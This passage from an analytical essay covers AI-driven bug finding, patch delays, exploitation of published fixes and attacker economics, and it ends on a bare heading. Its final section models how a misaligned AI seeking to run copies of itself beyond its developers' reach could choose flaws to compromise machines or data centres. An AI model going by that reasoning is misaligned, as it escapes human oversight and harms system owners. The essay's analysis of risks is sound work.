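The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 Glasswing fixes, far fewer than 629, with only 15 new ones in two months. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every released fix that Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but it is still small next to the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

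### From a report to an installed fix

Someone first has to check whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is, a step known as triage. By 2 November, outside security firms had checked 17% of the findings from Anthropic's models and judged 94.2% of those to be real. The 94.2% includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

The severity ratings were less accurate. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and they agreed with 62% of those ratings. Triage is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports about 6,000 checks in six months. At that rate, the backlog would take more than two years to clear, even if the models found no new flaws.

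Maintainers then have to write and test a repair. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. The average counts only finished repairs, so it leaves out the slowest ones. PHP2Shell took 71 days to repair. Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to act. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

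A finished fix still has to get into a version that people can install. One Firefox fix was public for 18 days before the version containing it came out. Many projects also maintain several versions at once, so someone has to copy each fix from the newest code into the older releases (*backporting*). *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on fixes that never made it into a released version. These gaps used to be hard to find, but attackers and defenders can now find them easily.

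For downstream packaging, the next step, Barnes mentions container images as well as the Linux distributors. These images are ready-made bundles of a program and everything it needs, and companies build their own images on top of them. A site whose image is three layers deep gets the fix only after someone has rebuilt every layer.

Installing patches can take the longest. *CyberBinGym* (2026) cites research finding that even critical systems may run for months or years without a patch that has already been released. As Anthropic acknowledges, its 629 fixes therefore do not mean that 629 flaws are gone from people's computers.

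### Chrome, old phones and factory machines

How quickly a fix arrives depends heavily on the product that contains the shared code. The table shows who has to act after Chromium or Linux developers publish one.

| Product | Who has to act | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Google, then the user | the old version runs until the user restarts the browser |
| Desktop program built on Chromium | the framework's developers, the program's maker, the user | the maker may be several versions behind |
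| Android phone | Google, the chip maker, the phone maker, the user | the phone maker stops issuing updates |
| Home router | the manufacturer, the owner | the owner doesn't know about the update |
| Factory controller | the supplier, the machine's maker, the factory | installing it may mean stopping production |

Chrome fixes have the shortest route to users because Google controls nearly all of it. In 2023 Google said that its average delay between publishing a fix and releasing it to users had fallen from 35 days to about 15, and it switched to weekly security updates to shorten the delay further.

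Slack, Discord and many other desktop programs contain their own copy of Chromium, usually through a framework called Electron. Updating Chrome doesn't update these copies. Someone who has Chrome and five such programs may have six versions of the engine and depend on a different company to update each one. These programs mostly display their makers' own content, so attackers have fewer ways to reach the engine than they do in a browser.

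An old Android phone can have both kinds of update. Chrome updates arrive through Google's app store, often for years after the phone's maker has stopped updating the phone, but a kernel fix has to come from the maker. *Aftershock* (2026) shows why relying on the maker is dangerous. In the study, AI agents turned fixed Linux kernel flaws into Android exploits for hundreds of dollars each. The Linux fixes were public, but many phones hadn't received them.

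Routers and industrial equipment usually benefit less from shared fixes. A factory may run a controller for 20 years and stop the production line only once a year, and it may need to repeat safety tests after changing the software. Isolating the controller from other networks is often more practical than patching it. A controller that is never patched gains little protection from running the same code as thousands of other factories.

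### How a fix reveals the flaw

Anyone who compares a program before and after a repair can learn what was wrong with it, as somebody did with the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. Companies that keep their source code secret still have to send out the repaired program, and attackers can compare it with the old version.

Turning a published fix into a working exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Anthropic then tested how quickly its own models could do it. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview produced eight working Firefox exploits in about twelve hours, while the next best model produced two. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public. That fix took 18 days to reach users.

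The Windows kernel was a harder test because the model had no source code. The model still triggered 18 of 21 recently patched flaws and produced exploits for eight. Digital Today reports that the first working demonstration took 31 minutes and the slowest exploit about 5.7 hours. All of these exploits require an attacker to already have some access to the machine.

Limiting access to the strongest models doesn't stop attackers from turning published fixes into exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave published Firefox fixes to GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. For about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the visitor loaded a web page. The researchers succeeded against six recent Firefox releases before users could get the corrected version,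 so installing updates promptly would not have protected those users in that period.

Attackers have started to work this way too. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers found in November on an attacker's server left open to the internet. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the system monitored popular web applications for updates, identified what each patch repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. The discovery doesn't show how often the system succeeded.

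Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe a campaign that began at the end of August, in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents started with an empty workspace and reached their first victim in less than four hours. They went on to break into 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. Many companies give themselves 7 or 30 days to install a patch, and Amazon's security chief has questioned whether such deadlines still make sense.

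Attackers may sometimes find a flaw without seeing the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. This makes embargoes like the one on PHP2Shell riskier, since attackers can learn almost as much from a vague rumour as from a leaked patch.

Mozilla could close Firefox's 18-day gap by publishing the source code of a fix only when the new version is ready. Holding back the code is harder for a component that others build on. The makers of Edge and Opera need Chromium's fixes before they can protect their own users, so Google has to choose between sharing fixes with everyone at once and sharing them secretly with a growing group of companies.

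### The maintainers' workload

PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October. In the same period it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

The PHP Foundation (2026) had already announced a new security team in May, funded by a grant from the open-source security project Alpha-Omega. Its paid developers could set aside other work to deal with PHP2Shell, but the last steps still depended partly on a volunteer, Ondřej Surý. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how he prepared installable packages when PHP moved the release forward.

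The curl project has begun to restrict private reports of flaws. In May its leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos Preview to one of low severity. Of a later series of 34 reports, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the rest, by VulnCheck's count. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves the developers the work of keeping those flaws secret, but anyone can read about a flaw before it is fixed.

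Other maintainers have had better experiences. One whose project had an audit last year, and many AI searches since, said Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and sent better reports than anyone else that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so the comments don't represent maintainers in general. Still, they fit the difference between the programmes. Maintainers mostly want someone else to do the checking and repairing, and Anthropic's opt-in scanner leaves the checking to them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

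OpenSSL's developers have also had to deal with several AI searches at once. VulnCheck notes that AISLE had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. A maintainer has to read a duplicate report and compare it with the earlier one before closing it, so even a correct report can waste their time.

The Linux kernel is much better staffed. Fixing OpenAI's 948 flaws would take about that many patches, equal to 1.2% of the changes that kernel developers accepted in 2025, and the project as a whole can handle that. But old drivers contain many flaws and may have one part-time maintainer or none, and testing a repair can require hardware that hardly anyone still owns.

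### Do defenders and attackers find the same flaws?

When a defender finds and fixes a flaw that an attacker already knows about, the attacker loses it. How much a defensive search helps therefore depends on how often defenders and attackers find the same flaw, which is called a bug collision.

Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection's flaws each year, and that an exploit lasts almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 reported flaws, mainly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% are discovered independently at least twice within a year. If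 an attacker starts with 100 secret flaws, about 84 remain secret after three years at RAND's rate, and about 51 at 20% a year.

The studies' estimates differ mostly because they cover different flaws. A collector keeps exploits that are likely to last, while people who report browser flaws for rewards often search the same popular code with similar tools. Both estimates predate AI systems that can search a whole codebase in days.

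Evidence from 2026 suggests that collisions have become more common, at least for flaws that AI can find easily. Three groups reported the PHP2Shell flaws within two weeks, and about a third of OpenAI's kernel flaws were already under public discussion. OpenAI also reports that its model found a flaw in Firefox, that Firefox's makers fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, and that the fix led five of the six teams attacking Firefox to withdraw. Those teams apparently depended on the same flaw, although other changes in the same update as the fix could also have broken their exploits.

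Anthropic's ledger is harder to interpret. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,650 in November. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. That is probably part of the explanation, but VulnCheck also says Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump may mostly reflect when Anthropic recorded the duplicates. Duplicates make up about 4% of all Anthropic's findings but more than a fifth of the 7,349 in the ledger. Neither figure is a yearly collision rate like those from 2017, and some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own agents found twice.

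VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and it concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the count would also be low if Anthropic had found dangerous flaws early enough for defenders to fix them before any attacker learned of them, which is what Glasswing is supposed to achieve.

### If defenders fix 90% of the flaws

Suppose defenders fix 90% of the findable flaws in a component, and an attacker secretly holds 100 of them, drawn at random. About 10 of the attacker's flaws survive. The chance that defenders have fixed all 100 is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. To have an even chance of fixing all 100, defenders would have to fix about 99.3% of all findable flaws.

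An attacker with fewer flaws is much more likely to lose all of them to a defensive search. A criminal group that holds five has a 59% chance of losing them all. The same search could stop small groups for a while but leave an intelligence agency that holds many flaws with plenty still to use.

The flaws attackers hold are not really a random sample, though. If a component has 1,000 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and defenders fix 98% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, they have fixed 90% overall. But an attacker who held only hard flaws would still have 90% of them on average, compared with 2% for an attacker who held only easy ones.

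| The attacker's 100 flaws | Flaws that survive |
|---|---|
| 99 easy, 1 hard | 3 |
| 91 easy, 9 hard (a random draw) | 10 |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 46 |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 72 |

The teams that withdrew from Pwn2Own resemble the top row, while RAND's collection, whose exploits lasted for years, resembles the bottom one. An attacker with a better model than the defenders would also have mostly flaws that the defenders struggle to find, so it matters a great deal who gets the strongest model first and how long they keep that lead.

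These numbers assume that everyone installs the fixes. If a random 70% of machines do, the share of the attacker's 100 flaws fixed on an average machine falls from 90% to 63%, leaving it open to 37 flaws instead of 10. A machine that never gets updates is open to all 100, and the published fixes also help other attackers find the flaws.

Programmers also keep adding new flaws, but defenders have an advantage with these if they search every change as soon as someone proposes it. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chromium's V8, and developers fixed three within days of introducing them. A flaw fixed that quickly may never get into a finished version of Chrome.

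### When the update is the problem

Fast, uniform updates may help defend against exploits that take an hour to write, but they also let whoever controls the update channel damage every machine connected to it, by accident or on purpose.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file with new rules for recognising attacks. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have. Because the program ran inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

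CrowdStrike's faulty rule file crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines. It did so much harm because the company's customers include large airlines, banks and hospitals, whose computers failed at the same time. CrowdStrike had released new versions of its program in stages, but sent rule files to everyone at once. If it had sent this file to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. An hour's wait gives attackers little extra time compared with the 18 days that Firefox users waited for a fix.

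A short trial period doesn't help against sabotage that leaves the software working. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years one volunteer maintained it in his spare time. A contributor using the name Jia Tan offered help, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to hand over more control. After about a year and a half of useful work, Jia Tan gained the ability to publish new versions, and in February and March 2024 published two that contained a hidden backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote login service.

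Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and warned the public on 29 March, five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the code was in test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not in the stable versions that most servers run. Automatic updates that installed every new release immediately would have delivered the backdoor to far more machines.

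The XZ attack depended on an exhausted volunteer who was glad of help, and AI-generated reports are now adding to the work of many people in the same position. The attack is also a reason to treat urgent security fixes differently from other updates. Stable Linux distributions backport security fixes and leave most other changes until later, which kept the XZ backdoor out. But somebody has to backport each fix by hand or check an automated backport, and if they miss one, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

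## Would superhuman bug finding pay off mainly through shared components?

When exploits become easier to develop, rare software becomes worth attacking too, while common software remains just as valuable a target. How much of the gain comes from shared components depends on the attacker's goal. A criminal extorting companies, a spy with one target and an AI system trying to control as many computers as possible would each search different software for bugs.

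Bug finding is superhuman if it finds and exploits flaws faster and more cheaply than the best human teams. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, at about $1,280 per exploit, may already meet that standard for local flaws.

### When is a component worth searching?

An attacker who wants money should search a component if

installed base × exploitable share × value per machine > cost of a working exploit

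If an exploit works on 10% of installations and earns $10 on each of those, the average installation is worth $1. An exploit that costs $1 million therefore needs an installed base of a million to break even, and one that costs $1,000 needs a thousand. These costs have to include failed searches.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use almost the same formula in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. This is why human attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users.

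The value of a machine to an attacker varies enormously. WannaCry brought in less than 50 cents for each machine it locked, while Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million after a single break-in. The table shows how many installations an exploit needs to cover its cost, again assuming that 10% of them are exploitable.

| Value per machine | $1 million exploit | $1,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20 million installations | 20,000 |
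| $10 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

In the bottom right corner, a program that only one company uses is just worth attacking, because a 10% chance of earning $10,000 covers the $1,000 cost. Cheap exploits therefore matter most for software that has few users but protects something valuable.

### If exploits become a thousand times cheaper

In a simple model, the most common component is on a billion machines, the second on half a billion, the third on a third of a billion, and the component at rank *r* on a billion divided by *r*. City sizes roughly follow this pattern, but component installations may not.

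| Cost of an exploit | Components worth searching | Their installations | Share of the ten most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 7.5 billion | 39% |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 14.4 billion | 20% |

The ten most common components have 2.9 billion installations in both rows. Their share falls because 999,000 more components have become worth searching, averaging about 6,900 installations each. An attacker would have to build a thousand times as many exploits to reach less than twice as many installations.

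The result depends heavily on how quickly installed bases shrink from the most common components to the rarest. If they fall as 1/*r*^1.5 instead, the ten most common components have 83% of the worthwhile installations at $1 million per exploit and 77% at $1,000. To find out how much rare software matters, someone would have to measure the real curve, and there are only rough guesses of the installed base for most components.

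The calculation also assumes that every exploit costs the same, works on the same share of machines and earns the same amount per machine. In practice, a browser exploit costs far more than one for a neglected photo viewer, which makes rare software a more attractive target than the calculation suggests.

The model also favours rare software too much because it treats each installation as a separate machine, when one laptop runs hundreds of components. An attacker who already controls a laptop through its browser gains nothing by breaking its photo viewer. If three exploits each work on a random 10% of the same billion machines, together they reach 271 million, not the 300 million the model would count. An exploit for a rare program adds most when the program runs on machines that exploits for common components can't reach.

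Attackers may also be unable to use every machine they compromise. A gang with ten negotiators can't extort a million companies at once, so the value of each extra machine eventually falls. This reduces the advantage of targeting the most common components.

### The case for shared components

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) gives the most direct argument that bug finding would pay off mainly through shared components. It measures the danger of a flaw by multiplying how common that type of flaw is, how widely the software is deployed and how likely someone is to exploit it. If three or four collections of software ran 90% of the world's machines, an attacker would need only one exploit for each collection to put those machines at risk, no matter how many thousands of other flaws existed.

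That is an upper limit, because it ignores the conditions that kept WannaCry and PHP2Shell off most of the machines with the flawed code. But the argument holds even if the figure is well below 90%. An exploit that works on 1% of a billion machines still reaches a thousand times as many as one that works on every copy of a program with 10,000 users.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a similar argument about many AI agents that run on the same underlying model. In their mathematical model, a larger group of identical agents is a more attractive target if the attacker's prize grows with the group and the cost of the attack doesn't. Common components have an advantage in the break-even rule under the same two conditions. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, call their numerical values illustrative.

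Shared components are also often easier to study. Anyone can download the source code of Linux, OpenSSL or PHP, run it on their own machine and test an exploit thousands of times without alerting a victim. An attacker doesn't need to know which products contain a library before searching it for flaws. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, notes that one flaw in such a library can expose applications and network equipment from many manufacturers.

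### The case for rare software

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a shortage of skilled people has protected most of the world's software. The best exploit developers work on browsers and phones because those exploits earn the most money and admiration. Few want to spend months on a hospital's printers. AI agents don't get bored, so Ptacek expects attackers to stop choosing targets carefully and "aim at everything".

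Ptacek worries less about Chrome, iOS and Android, which have expert staff and update themselves, whereas someone may have to drive to a regional bank and press a button to update one of its machines. He also thinks that keeping source code secret now gives little protection, because an AI agent can work directly from the compiled program.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested part of this idea on browser extensions, small programs that add features to Chrome. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model at the time, look for flaws in 200 extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand. Three were high-severity. One extension fetched instructions from a web address that its developer had allowed to expire, so anyone who registered the address could have controlled what the extension did.

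The search cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw. This excludes the researchers' time and the work of writing exploits, which the model couldn't yet do. Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were still too expensive. Only one developer replied and fixed the flaw, which suggests that flaws in rare programs can stay unfixed for a long time even after someone reports them.

The 2025 argument depended partly on AI not yet being good at finding new flaws in popular software, which made easy flaws in unpopular software look like the best opportunity. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting flaws in every major browser. Attackers with a model that strong can target popular software as well as rare software.

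The other objection is that exploits for shared components don't last. Maintainers of popular products often fix flaws faster, many other people search the same code, and an exploit becomes less useful once victims notice it. Suppose each break-in has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the exploit. An attacker who breaks into machines gradually can then expect about 1,000 break-ins before somebody notices, whether the component is on 50,000 machines or a billion. At $10 a machine, the exploit earns about $10,000, so it isn't worth $1 million even on the most common component. An attacker who hits every machine on the same day avoids this limit, but has to profit from all of them before their owners react.

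Bruce Schneier expects custom programs to be *safer* because outsiders usually can't get the code. He and Ptacek are mostly talking about different software. Anyone who buys a printer gets a copy of the program inside it and can study it. A booking system that runs only on one company's server is much harder to examine, because outsiders can send it requests but can't read its code.

Spies may try to steal the code instead. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google's threat researchers (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2025 campaign linked to China that sought technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. The spies could then search any stolen code for flaws in those companies' products.

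Owners of custom software have one advantage over most attackers, because they can give an AI system the source code. A company could search its booking system for the same $1,000 an attacker would spend, and fix what it finds without waiting for anyone else. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that customers might also use AI to find and patch flaws in products they buy. Such a patch could break the product, and it may be unclear who would be liable. But it would shorten the long wait for repairs to rare software, if the customer has someone to run the search.

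### Which products do attackers exploit now?

Counts of exploited flaws from several organisations show a more mixed pattern than we would expect if shared components gave attackers nearly all their gains. In that case, most exploited flaws should be in a few giant codebases.

CISA keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used. It added 245 in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. Microsoft had 39 of the additions, Apple nine, and Chromium and the Linux kernel seven each, according to heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. Together, these very common platforms had 62.

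Another 33 were in products from Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti, Citrix and SonicWall. These companies sell network and security products to businesses, including firewalls and *VPN appliances*, devices that employees use to connect to their company's network from outside. No other name on the list had more than five of the remaining 150 flaws, which made up 61% of the total.

Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Of these, 39 were in operating systems, 21 in security and networking products, and fewer than nine in browsers. They also counted 14 in *edge devices*, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet, as many firewalls do. Twenty manufacturers each had just one exploited zero-day.

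For 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers exploited flaws of every kind, including those that already had a patch. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports 141 such flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, adds that 14% of the 141 were in edge and security appliances.

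Two security companies counted in other ways. VulnCheck counted the products that contained newly exploited flaws, and 191 of the 672 were network edge devices, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Cisco Talos ranked the 100 flaws that attackers targeted most often, and Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* summarises the results.

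| Count | Period | Very common platforms or shared libraries | Network and security products |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 245 additions | 2025 | 25% (Microsoft, Apple, Chromium, Linux) | 13% (five manufacturers) |
| Google's 90 zero-days | 2025 | about half (operating systems and browsers) | 23% |
| VulnCheck's 672 products | 2025 | not given | 28% |
| Talos's 100 most targeted flaws | 2025 | about 25% (frameworks and libraries) | 23% |
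| Google's 141 exploited flaws | January to August 2026 | not given | 14% |

Network and security products make up 13% to 28% of each count, although they are a tiny part of the world's computers. The attackers who used PHP2Shell against firewalls found only about 19,000 firewalls of the make they were targeting. These products have a modest installed base but score well on every other factor in the break-even rule. They are often reachable from the internet, units of the same model run the same build, and breaking into one may give an attacker access to a whole company.

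Caitlin Condon, head of security research at VulnCheck, told CyberScoop that much of the code in network devices has hardly changed in about a decade, and that attackers have copies of this software and already search it automatically. AI would therefore make these searches easier, at least for this kind of product, rather than introduce a new practice.

These counts can hide shared components, since a firewall may contain Linux, OpenSSL and PHP. But most flaws in network equipment don't seem to be widely shared. Talos examined the 50 most targeted flaws and found that about 66% were in device firmware and tended to affect only particular hardware models. Another 14% were in platform software, where a single flaw can expose routers, switches and controllers at once.

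The best evidence for a payoff through shared components comes from Cisco Talos's list of the vulnerabilities attackers targeted most often in 2025. The top three were React2Shell, Log4Shell and a flaw in the PHP testing library PHPUnit, all of which are in shared libraries. React2Shell ranked first even though it was public for less than a month of the year.

A flaw can be targeted often without having many victims. Researchers had published 236 working exploits for React2Shell by the end of 2025, and the first wave of attacks affected more than 60 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Four zero-days in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations, initially led to break-ins at more than 400 organisations. SharePoint has far fewer installations than React, but a break-in can give an attacker a company's internal documents.

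Most exploited flaws affect few organisations. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite Kenna Security research in which only 6% of exploited vulnerabilities affected more than 1% of organisations. A list of flaws therefore understates the importance of the few that reach much of the internet, and those are more likely to be in common components.

Every count in the table also leaves out nearly all custom software. A flaw usually gets a CVE number only if it is in a product that several organisations can use, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting one. If AI were helping attackers break into thousands of one-off booking systems, these lists would barely change. The data can be used to compare giant codebases with mid-sized products, but not to measure how much attackers gain from software that only one organisation uses.

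### Has AI changed the pattern yet?

In the break-even model, cheaper exploits should lead attackers to target more products. The *Vendor Exploitation Scorecard* from 0dayNews, a little-known site that tallies CISA's catalogue, provides a partial test. In the twelve months to late November 2026, the catalogue gained 53 entries for the five network and security companies, up from 33 in 2025, and 73 for Microsoft, Apple, Google and Linux, up from 62.

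Exploited flaws in the mid-sized products therefore grew faster, by 61% compared with 18%. But Cisco's rise from eight to 23 accounts for three-quarters of the five companies' increase, so one company's bad year could explain most of the difference. The two periods also overlap by a month, and the newer Google figure includes products other than Chromium.

By Google's count, attackers exploited about 11 flaws a month in 2025 and about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that already had a patch, possibly because AI helps attackers work out what each patch repaired. New zero-days also rose, from an average of eight a month to 11. By those rounded averages, zero-days account for nearly half of the increase.

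Attackers who start from a published fix can skip the search for a flaw, because the defenders have already done it. An AI system called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which companies use to give technical staff remote access to their systems. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more joined within a week. Starting from a fix makes exploits easier to develop for any product with public patches, however many users it has.

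Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year. Evidently, something besides the difficulty of finding flaws was also limiting attackers.

Attackers are also targeting browsers more again. *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported Chrome's sixth exploited zero-day of the year on 4 September. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reported another within days, fixed in an update that covered 230 flaws. Attackers had therefore exploited at least seven Chrome zero-days by early September, compared with fewer than nine across all browsers in 2025. It is too early to say that attackers are leaving well-defended code for easier targets.

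### Attackers who want money

Criminals can earn the most by attacking software that protects something a company will pay for. In 2025 Google attributed nine zero-days to groups that probably or certainly wanted money. One group attacked Oracle E-Business Suite, which large organisations use to manage finances and staff, weeks before a patch was available. It then emailed executives at many companies, claiming to have stolen their data. Hardly anyone runs this software at home, but one installation can be worth more to criminals than thousands of home computers.

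AI could raise the value of a home computer to a criminal as well as change the cost of breaking into it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues gave a model the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without being told what to look for, the model identified an employee who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. If AI raised the average value of a machine from $10 to $100, an exploit would need only a tenth as many installations to pay for itself.

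This would make rare programs profitable to exploit, but it would also make an exploit for a common component ten times more valuable. Criminals would still have to make threats, collect payment and risk arrest for each victim.

beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that in 2026 Google said it had stopped criminals who had used an AI model to find a zero-day and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Such plans make sense for widely used software. But even with better bug finding, many criminals don't need a flaw because they log in with stolen passwords.

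Mid-sized business products look like the best targets for profit-seeking criminals at today's costs. If exploits became a thousand times cheaper, criminals could also profit from much smaller products. Shared components would matter mainly when they give access to many valuable companies at once.

### Spies with one target

A spy who wants one ministry's emails cares about the value of that target and the chance that an exploit works there, not how many other people use the ministry's software.

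Cheap searches help such a spy a great deal. Suppose the ministry has 20 programs that outsiders can reach, four common and 16 rare, and that each search has a 10% chance of producing a usable exploit. The spy's chance of getting in is 34% if they search only the common programs and 88% if they search all 20. Searching the rare programs would cost an extra $16 million at $1 million per search, but only $16,000 at $1,000 per search.

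These numbers are invented, and the rare programs may be harder to obtain. Still, the spy needs only one way in, so an organisation can't rely on well-defended common software if it also runs a forgotten visitor registration system.

Spies already choose which software to attack according to their target. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to government espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances. Companies that sell spyware to governments concentrated on phones and browsers, because they want to watch individuals. Google could attribute 42 of the year's 90 zero-days, 18 of them to these companies or their customers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

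Spyware companies care how many people use a phone, even though each of their customers may watch only a few people, because they can sell the same exploit for a popular phone to many governments. They also have fewer products to choose from than someone attacking a ministry, since most people carry one of two kinds of phone and don't run a VPN appliance.

### An AI that wants as many machines as possible

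Some people who study the risks of AI worry that a *misaligned* AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might take over computers to run copies of itself where its developers can't switch it off. In September 2026 Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. The breaches show that AI systems can get into real networks outside their developers' control, though this is very different from seizing computing power across the internet.

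An AI with this aim wouldn't need to earn money from each machine, so it would choose flaws mainly by how many machines they reach. Suppose each flaw reaches a random 5% of all hosts (computers connected to a network), independently of the others. Then *n* flaws leave a fraction 0.95^*n* of hosts untouched. With 14 flaws, that fraction is about 49%, so the AI reaches just over half.

| Flaws | Hosts reached |
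|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

Exploiting rare software is a poor way to reach half of all hosts. If each flaw reached 10,000 hosts out of a billion, the AI would need about 69,000 flaws. At $1,000 per exploit, that would cost $69 million. Fourteen exploits for common components would cost $14 million even at $1 million each. Shared components are therefore most clearly better when the aim is to reach as many machines as possible.

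But 5% is a generous assumption, since the hypothetical component described earlier was exploitable on only 0.3% of the servers that had it. If each flaw reached 0.3% of all hosts, an AI would need 231 flaws to reach half. Strangers would have to be able to exploit each flaw over the network, and none of OpenAI's 948 kernel exploits meets that condition.

The number of flaws needed also depends on whether they affect hosts independently. If each flaw reached 5% of hosts and the AI could choose flaws whose victims never overlapped, ten would be enough to reach half of all hosts. Overlap is more likely, because a host with good firewalls is hard to reach through any component. If 40% of hosts were completely out of reach and each flaw still reached 5% of the total, the AI would need 21 flaws to reach half of all hosts, and couldn't reach more than 60% with any number.

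Controlling half of all hosts also wouldn't mean controlling half of all computing power. The largest AI models run on specialised chips, most of which are in data centres owned by a few companies. Millions of home routers and security cameras would be nearly useless for running them. An AI trying to run copies of itself might therefore concentrate on a few valuable targets, as a spy would, and flaws in the data centres' private management software might be as useful to it as flaws in Linux.

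An AI program with lower hardware requirements could make better use of ordinary machines. It could also use them to send messages, hide its location or attack other computers. The coverage calculation describes these uses better than it describes seizing enough chips to train a new model.

### Could AI tailor an exploit to every build?

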